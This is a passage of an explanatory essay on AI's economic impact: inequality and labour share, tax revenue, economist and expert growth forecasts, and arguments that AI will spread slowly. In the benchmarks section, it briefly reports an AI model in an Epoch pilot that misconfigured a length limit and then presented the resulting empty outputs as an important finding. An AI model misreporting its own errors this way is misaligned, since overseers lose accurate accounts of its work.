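Capital is already concentrated in the United States. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for holdings of public shares. The highest on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation the coefficient might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned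 the same return, and would keep rising if the rich saved at a higher rate or earned higher returns. Rich investors also have better access to private companies, which hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines for underused workers to operate.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, it could reach 100% only if investors kept adding machines forever. Investors will keep adding them only while a new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. Fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so they lose value faster. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a new machine must earn 33% a year, however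 many already exist. Once returns fall below that, the stock of machines stops growing, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

That hurdle is high but possible to clear. Each dollar of US capital already produces about 40 cents of output a year, and fully automatic machines that produced as much would clear it. A shortage of land or energy could still eventually bring the return below 33%. But a capital share of 80% would leave workers with a fifth of income, compared with just over half today. Albrecht's objection is therefore a much stronger argument against unlimited inequality than against a large increase in it.

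### Would people still pay for human work?

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as machines make other goods cheap, people will be richer and will spend more of their income on services they value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Something similar happened when machines took over farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now. Imas calls these services the "relational sector" and uses Starbucks as an example. The company spent several years automating its coffee-making and running its shops with fewer staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

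Imas and Graelin Mandel also asked people to bid for art prints. People valued a one-of-a-kind print more than one of many copies, by 44% if a human made it and by 21% if an AI did. Imas claims that labour's share of income would stay substantial, but not that it would hold steady. He thinks the argument fits rich countries best.

Trammell agrees that someone with a warehouse full of luxury goods would rather have a concert ticket than twice as many goods, but he expects such preferences to slow the fall in labour's share without stopping it. Concerts take time that people could spend on machine-made entertainment, and getting richer does not give them more time. Inventors also keep finding substitutes for whatever is scarce. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals introduced so many other drinks. Both men cite a study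 by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share fell anyway, because technology created new uses for capital even faster.

Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of US GDP, according to Forethought. The relational sector, as Imas defines it, is much larger because it includes schools and hospitals. But patients who insist on a human nurse today may be paying for skills that machines lack, so their choices are weak evidence of what they would pay for a human nurse once machines had those skills.

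Laws could reserve some jobs for people regardless of what customers want. Korinek and Suh give judges, priests and lawmakers as examples. Such laws would be hard to defend if, say, AI judges proved fairer than human ones. Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that, starting in year 14 of the 20-year path to AGI, slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages then keep rising, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have. Korinek expects some reasons for human work to outlast legal barriers, including authentic human connection, identity in sport and the arts, religious practice, and oversight of AI.

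Comparative advantage would leave people something to sell even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a person can write two reports or give one lesson in a day, while an AI system can write 1,000 reports or give 100 lessons. The system's owner gives up ten reports for each lesson, but the person gives up only two, so the person does better to give lessons and can charge up to ten reports for each. In Restrepo's model, the AI economy is so large that it supplies lessons too, which fixes their price at ten reports.

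But ten reports might not buy a day's food. When Tabarrok argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless, one of the most common replies was that horses must have kept some comparative advantage over engines, yet their numbers collapsed (*What About The Horses?*, 2025). *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that nothing in economics guarantees as many jobs as people want, or pay above any particular level. Unlike horses, people can own capital and vote for a share of what it earns.

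### What a smaller labour share would do to tax revenue

Rich countries generally tax dividends and capital gains at lower effective rates than wages. If income shifted from workers to owners, governments would therefore collect less from each dollar of output, while more people would need support. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. If output is $100, split evenly between the two, the government collects $22.50. If wages fall to a tenth of output, it collects $16.50. Output would have to rise by 36% to make up the difference, which would take just over a year at 30% annual growth but almost sixteen years at 2%.

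As a remedy, Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital. They concede that it would need international agreement, because investors can avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere. The higher the return on capital, the faster they can shift it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. The investor would have twice as much capital there as in the other country after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return.

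Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax on capital would hurt workers, because people would save less, firms would have fewer machines, and wages would fall. In Korinek and Suh's model, this happens only while human labour is still scarce. After the collapse, the wage no longer depends on the number of machines, so the tax can't lower it. The tax would still slow growth. If a dollar of machines produced a dollar of output a year, cutting investment from 35% of output to 30% would take five percentage points off annual growth.

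Land and minerals can't move abroad, and taxing them does not reduce their supply. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, which limits what such a tax could raise. A flat tax on consumption has a broader base and does not discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Trammell and Patel added this option to their essay in January 2026, but warn that it would not stop capital ownership from becoming completely concentrated in the long run.

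## What do economists forecast when they are asked?

Most economists who answer surveys expect AI to raise growth slightly over the next few decades, even if it surpasses people at most kinds of work. People who build AI expect a much larger increase, and the two groups' different views of the technology explain only part of the gap.

### Growth with and without rapid AI progress

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast the US economy based on everything they believed, then again under three scenarios for what AI could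 do by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. This goes beyond most definitions of AGI, which leave out physical work. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

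| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall growth forecast for 2025–29 is consistent with their forecasts for each scenario. Their median forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario, 2.6% for the moderate and 3.3% for the rapid, which average 2.5% when weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. So they took the progress they expected into account but thought it would do little for growth.

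The figures for 2025–29 show little about powerful AI, because the systems in the rapid scenario need not exist until the end of 2030. By 2045 the economy would have had more than fourteen years to absorb them, yet the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%. That would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast. Free and unlimited AI would produce the same gain by taking over tasks that make up a fifth of costs, according to the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5. A fifth is low for machines that surpass people at most tasks, which suggests that the economists expected much of what AI could do to go unused.

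The economists' written reasons fit this reading. The most common was that new technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Other reasons were an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that unrest, or large numbers of people leaving work, would reduce output if AI advanced rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that several doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so.

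The economists expected larger changes in work and the distribution of income.

| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | Recent value | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% (2025) | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | – | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share of output | 55.5% (2025) | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% (2023) | 75% | 80% |
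| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Unemployment stays low in these forecasts because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Karger and colleagues compare the slow and rapid scenarios and attribute a loss of around 10 million jobs to AI. Rapid progress makes the economy 25% larger but the median household only 7% richer.

The survey's sample and design may have skewed the forecasts. The team invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. Only two of the 69 economists who finished came from the group of well-known names, and the 69 were younger, less cited and more often European than the economists invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but this does not rule out that people willing to spend a day on such questions think differently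 from the rest. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which Karger and colleagues accept may have pulled the forecasts towards those rates.

### Is the disagreement about technology or economics?

The economists in Karger and colleagues' study seem to disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will improve. About 84% of the variation in their forecasts of growth to 2030 was each forecaster's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from different views of growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from different views of which scenario would happen. The study was testing a claim by Tom Cunningham, who collects forecasts of AI and growth, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about its economic effects.

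But this result depends on the economists expecting rapid AI to add little to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by only about 0.1 points. For someone who expected rapid AI to bring 30% growth, the same gap would change the forecast by almost four points. The test covers only people who expect modest effects, so it cannot establish why economists and AI developers disagree. The scenarios were also open to interpretation, so some of the apparent dispute about economics may be about how capable "rapid" AI would be.

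### Shorter polls and official projections

The economists polled for the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* in late 2025 answered the vaguer question of whether AI adoption would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe within ten years. With answers weighted by confidence, 46% of the US panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European figures were 44%, 50% and 6%.

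Nobody defined "substantial", and Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. An economist who read the word that way could agree and still forecast overall growth of 2.5%. Daron Acemoglu disagreed, arguing that applications that could raise productivity substantially did not exist yet and that complex organisations would need time to adopt them.

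A *Financial Times* poll of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, published on 18 October 2026, has the same limitation. In it, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026). That answer doesn't specify how large the gains would be.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 company executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. They expected it to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

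Most of the nine government and private growth forecasts for 2025–29 that Karger and colleagues compared with their result were lower than the economists' forecast. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, was above 2.5%. Estimates of AI's contribution vary more. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Even the low end would raise productivity by about 4% over the decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group, expects a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

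Economists also consider AI in short-run forecasts, through spending on chips and data centres. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists polled at the end of November most often expected the next US recession in 2029 or later, with a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Respondents gave the probability that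 most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then gave the year, assuming this happened.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, while the median superforecaster's midpoint was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s. The definition of AGI is strict. A system that beat professionals in every office job but one would not qualify, though its economic effect might be almost as large.

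That 20% by 2039 seems inconsistent with the 14% that economists gave the rapid scenario by 2030, which also includes robots, but the two forecasts came from different people answering different questions. The economists were choosing which of three descriptions would fit best, so progress slightly past the midpoint between moderate and rapid would count as rapid. The essay *Groupthink* praises the openness of the economists' survey but criticizes its scenarios as too optimistic to serve as anchors.

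Even within the standing panel, answers depend on how the question is worded. Asked how important AI would be by 2040, experts gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something far larger than a percentage point of growth, though the panel's median member does not expect AGI until mid-century.

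Forecasts of AI's progress on tests have quickly become outdated. The panel also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks later and before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had already risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert predicted by the end of the year.

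An older survey erred in the other direction. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, polled people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work tasks. The measures differ, since today's products may not help with every task that AI could in principle automate, but 40% by 2023 looks far too high on either. Growth depends more directly on the share of paid work that AI takes over than on test scores, so fast progress on tests is a weak reason to assume economic forecasts are too low.

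### Why AI developers expect more

Some AI developers forecast growth several times higher than any forecast in the table for rapid progress. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year.

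The economists Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, because abilities take a long and variable time to affect output. Their baseline is 4% to 5%. That is higher than the median economist's forecast for the rapid scenario, so agreeing with developers about the technology seems to raise an economist's forecast, though not to the developers' level.

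In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought that by then it could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This supports Cunningham's view, at least for these two groups, which seem to share a rough theory of the labour market but disagree about what AI will be able to do.

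The researchers then fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. The public's figure matches the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, and the staff's exceeds their extreme one. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for a growth rate directly, the median answer was 2.4%. The surveys took place months apart, and one concerned a single year while the other concerned a five-year average. Even so, people seem to give much lower figures when they forecast growth themselves than when a model calculates it from their answers about tasks. People asked directly may start from past growth, while the model's results depend on its assumptions about how savings on tasks turn into output.

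Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Staff may be seeing time savings that other workers will see later. But many of them write software, which AI speeds up more than most work, and people who doubt that AI will change much are less likely to join an AI company.

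A few forecasters have bet money on how fast the economy will grow. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether real US output per person will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so recovering from a recession would not be enough. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20% chance if the odds are fair. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues saw only a 10% chance that growth would average more than 7% in 2045–49, even with rapid AI progress.

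## Why might AGI change society slowly?

When Karger and colleagues asked economists why they expected so little extra growth from AI, the most common answer was that new technologies take decades to raise productivity. The fullest version of that argument for AI is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because its effects depend on people and organisations that change slowly however good the AI becomes.

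This claim is about how fast AI spreads, and it leaves open when AGI will arrive and how much it will eventually change. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could accept it, and a technology that takes forty years to spread can still transform an economy.

### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference.

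| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | AI becomes able to do new things | Large language models | Computing power, cost, and researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Applications | Developers turn the methods into products | AI code editors | Reliability, and the need to learn from real use |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | People making simple apps for themselves | The time it takes to learn and change habits |
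| Adaptation | Firms, social norms and laws change to suit the technology | Software tailored to each user | Coordination, regulation and politics |

Slow adoption also delays the next version of a product, because developers learn what it gets wrong by watching people use it.

A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered them, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason, and use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as the patient product work that their theory calls for. It also supports their opponents' case, because one software update increased use without waiting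 for people to change their habits.

If AI has to pass through all four stages, the date on which a laboratory builds AGI matters much less, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and helped to end a war almost at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have an effect. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" AGI. His definition covers intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he points out that it leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

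A threshold can still matter within a single job. If AI does nine of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, the firm still needs a bookkeeper, but it may not once AI does the tenth. If many jobs crossed that threshold in the same year, that would be something like a milestone for the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect different sectors to cross it at very different times, which would spread out the effect. That seems right if AI improves unevenly, but less certain if a single improvement, such as the ability to learn on the job, would take many occupations past the threshold.

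### Safety and competition

Safety concerns slow the spread of AI where its mistakes can harm people. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods because officials can understand and check them.

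A much more capable AI might have noticed the problem with the antibiotics. Also, if an AI system diagnoses better than doctors do, patients die while hospitals wait to use it, and the better the system is, the more pressure hospitals will face to adopt it. But hospitals can learn whether it is better only by testing it on real patients, which takes time even if it does turn out to be better.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of self-driving cars to argue that cautious companies don't necessarily lose to faster competitors. Waymo put its cars on the road cautiously and became the leader. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results, lost its licence and shut down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think caution partly explains Waymo's success, though four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample.

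Uber also provides the best example for the other side. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which compares the slow and fast views of AI, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman mentions Uber's disregard for taxi laws as the sort of behaviour that could let bold adopters of AI outcompete careful ones. Uber's two experiences are compatible because an unlicensed taxi ride usually does the passenger no harm, whereas a fatal crash makes the news and brings in the regulator. Companies probably lose ground to competitors by delaying in work where mistakes do little harm or are hard to trace, such as marketing, and by rushing where mistakes are deadly and visible.

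### Knowledge that comes only from use

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely let a bad car practise on millions of streets. Some problems also appear only in use, such as when Waymo cars crowded into a car park beside some flats and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

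Offices have a similar problem, because much of what employees know about how their organisation works is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI will have to learn separately in each industry, and perhaps in each firm for complicated work. Privacy rules and trade secrets make it harder to share what the AI learns.

Better AI could shorten this delay by learning more from each mistake. Suppose a product needs ten rounds of use and correction before it is reliable, and each round takes a year. If a better AI needed only three rounds, the product would be ready seven years sooner, even though each round still took a year. AI systems can also share what they learn in a way that people can't. Newman cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of an AI equivalent of its best engineers, with all of their unwritten knowledge.

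AI might install itself. OpenAI currently sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their work. An AI system that could read a firm's files, question its staff and connect itself to old software would do much of this work instead. The customer would still have to grant it access and decide whether to trust the result.

### Reorganising firms, or replacing them

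Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to need similar changes to benefit from AI. An AI that could do a whole job might make many of these changes unnecessary. A company doesn't redesign itself when it hires an accountant, who is given a manager and learns how the company works. If AI could start a job the same way, a firm could keep its structure and replace its staff one at a time.

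Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements". Many jobs combine tasks that are easy for AI with others that are hard for it. American truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, guard and secure their freight, make repairs, deal with customers and fill in paperwork, so software that only drives would replace part of the job. *AGI is not a milestone* adds that a system designed like o3 cannot learn new skills from experience unless its maker retrains it.

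Both replies are about weaknesses in the AI rather than in the firm. They would be much weaker if AI could learn on the job and, with a robot's body, unload a truck. This part of the case for slow change therefore depends on what AI can do, although Narayanan and Kapoor say their overall case does not.

New firms built around AI could also take customers from older ones that are slow to change. One such firm, Every, has almost 30 staff and reports in *After Automation* (2026) that it has automated everything it can in coding, writing, design and customer service, yet finds more work for people than before and still employs humans to answer customers. This is evidence that AI-based firms still need people, at least with the AI of May 2026. It is weaker evidence that such firms will be slow to replace others, because a company of 30 that does the work of 100 could add staff and still drive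 larger rivals out of business. New firms could probably replace a software supplier more easily than a hospital, which needs buildings, licences and patients' trust.

### When institutions become the bottleneck

Some delays would remain even if every firm wanted to move quickly. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot, though most are free to let AI transcribe their notes. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

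The economist Tyler Cowen said in 2025 that he considered OpenAI's o3 to be AGI, yet he expects growth to rise only modestly. He argues that the more productive AI becomes, the more human institutions limit what it achieves. For example, if AI came up with ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still get new medicines only as fast as regulators approved them. He also points out that health care, education and government make up a large part of a rich economy and tend to change slowly. His argument applies Charles Jones's weak-link idea to institutions. Cowen has guessed that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which would make the economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would be without AI.

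Institutions, unlike the laws of physics, can change when delay does enough harm. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But serious harm is not enough by itself, as air traffic control shows. Everyone could see that the pandemic was an emergency, whereas old control towers delay millions of travellers by a few minutes at a time. If the harm from delaying AI were as visible as the pandemic, for instance because a rival country was clearly pulling ahead, laws might change much faster than Cowen expects.

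Experiments on people and in the physical world take time, and no reform could remove that delay entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will need such experiments to go beyond existing knowledge in fields from medicine to economic policy, and that societies should not let AI developers rapidly expand these experiments. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take eight years. But if AI also chose better candidates, so that two in ten passed their trials instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. AI could therefore have a large effect on medicine eventually, even if almost none of it appeared in the first eight years.

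### *AI 2027* and the case for a sudden change

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. As Newman describes the scenario in Second Thoughts, a company develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, mostly inside its own laboratory. Large numbers of AI systems working as researchers monitor training experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and give the computing power to the rest. People are soon tempted to let AI act with less and less supervision.

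Narayanan and Kapoor think AI becomes good at a job partly by doing it, so progress has to wait for deployment. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI first becomes extraordinarily capable, mainly through coding and research that it can practise in a laboratory, and then needs little practice elsewhere. Newman adds that even AI no smarter than people could have a great effect if millions of copies worked at computer speed.

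Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI system's design cannot overcome limits that lie outside the system. This holds well for a drug trial or a court's timetable, but less well for building reliable products or learning how an office works, which a better system might do in less time. They accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without limit.

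According to Newman, the slow view rests on a prediction that AI will not quickly become so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. It also depends on a choice to keep people in charge of AI and not skimp on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to favour that choice because badly controlled AI makes costly errors, and they want regulation to reinforce it. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. If governments and companies ignored the prescription, AI could spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if they are right about how technology works.

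A forecast that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, made in 2021 for the years up to 2026 gives some support to the view that AGI will change society slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo himself conceded. So a forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and still misjudge its effects. People who are confident that those effects will take decades could also misjudge them.

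### How large the final effect could be

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the eventual change to be profound. They predict that people's work will increasingly consist of directing AI and checking its work, and they compare this with the shift away from manual labour since the Industrial Revolution. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, argues that "normal" is the wrong word, because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it doesn't address their claim that the change will be slow.

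They are less sure about growth, and answer "maybe" to whether AGI could eventually bring growth of 10% a year. They argue that steam power alone did not start the Industrial Revolution, because the Roman Empire had steam power and did not industrialize. AI may also speed up work without producing more of what people want. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many arguments, neither side is better off. This is a reason to expect a small final effect rather than a delayed one, and it applies only to work in which people mainly compete with one another.

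Even if AI spreads slowly, it could do serious damage long before it does much for productivity. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

### Benchmarks and real work

Researchers can test the gap between methods and applications more directly than the other parts of the argument. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam in 2023, but the exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models recall well. Much of a lawyer's most valuable work, such as preparing a filing, has no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to turn into a benchmark, or standard test of AI, the less it resembles what professionals do.

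Company demonstrations can mislead in a similar way. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had published neither the prompt nor the code. They still regard the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

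Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marks the results as it would mark an employee's. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A manager would have rejected or revised any work that fell short of 100%. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

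The November round tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard on any task. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer would accept. October's score of 65% could also overstate how close AI was to doing Epoch's work, because the models may have met the easier requirements first.

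AI agents are also far behind professionals at freelance work, though they are catching up quickly. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work with a professional's on paid projects such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model.

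These results support the claim that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do at work, but they do not show that institutions are holding AI back. A firm is not slow to adapt if it rejects work that fails a third of its requirements. Hong and colleagues suggest that such shortfalls may explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, Epoch was quick to automate part of that step and drop it from the test. But Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, and a bad chart hurts nobody, so it faces few of the barriers that would slow a hospital or a bank.

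### What would count against each side

Progress in AI's abilities does not test the view that change will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Ordinary economic statistics do not test it much yet either. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs, because US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But someone who expects sudden change could accept all of that and answer that AI was not yet good enough to cause such change.

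The evidence will become more informative once AI does a whole job as well as an employee for less money. If most firms still employed the same people in the same roles five years later, it would be hard to argue that capable AI easily overcomes barriers to adoption. If large firms replaced whole departments within a year or two, or new firms run mainly by AI took over established markets, that would seriously weaken the case for slow change. Safety-critical work would be an even better test, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly there. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. If it were, they would have underestimated how much intelligence alone can achieve.

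Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the world in 2027 will be much like it was in 2025, a forecast that can soon be checked. If 2027 ends with people still directing AI research and the economy growing at its usual rate, that will count against the timetable in *AI 2027*. It would not rule out a sudden change in the 2030s, once AI can do the jobs it still fails at.

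## How does the speed of adoption limit economic impact?

The longer a technology takes to spread, the less it adds to growth in any one year. If it will eventually raise output by 30%, and half of the economy has adopted it so far, output is about 15% higher than it would otherwise be. In general,

gain in output so far ≈ eventual gain × share of the economy that has adopted.

A technology's spread adds to growth while the share of people using it is rising. Once everyone uses it, the technology may still be very valuable, but its spread no longer adds to growth.

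### The S-shaped curve

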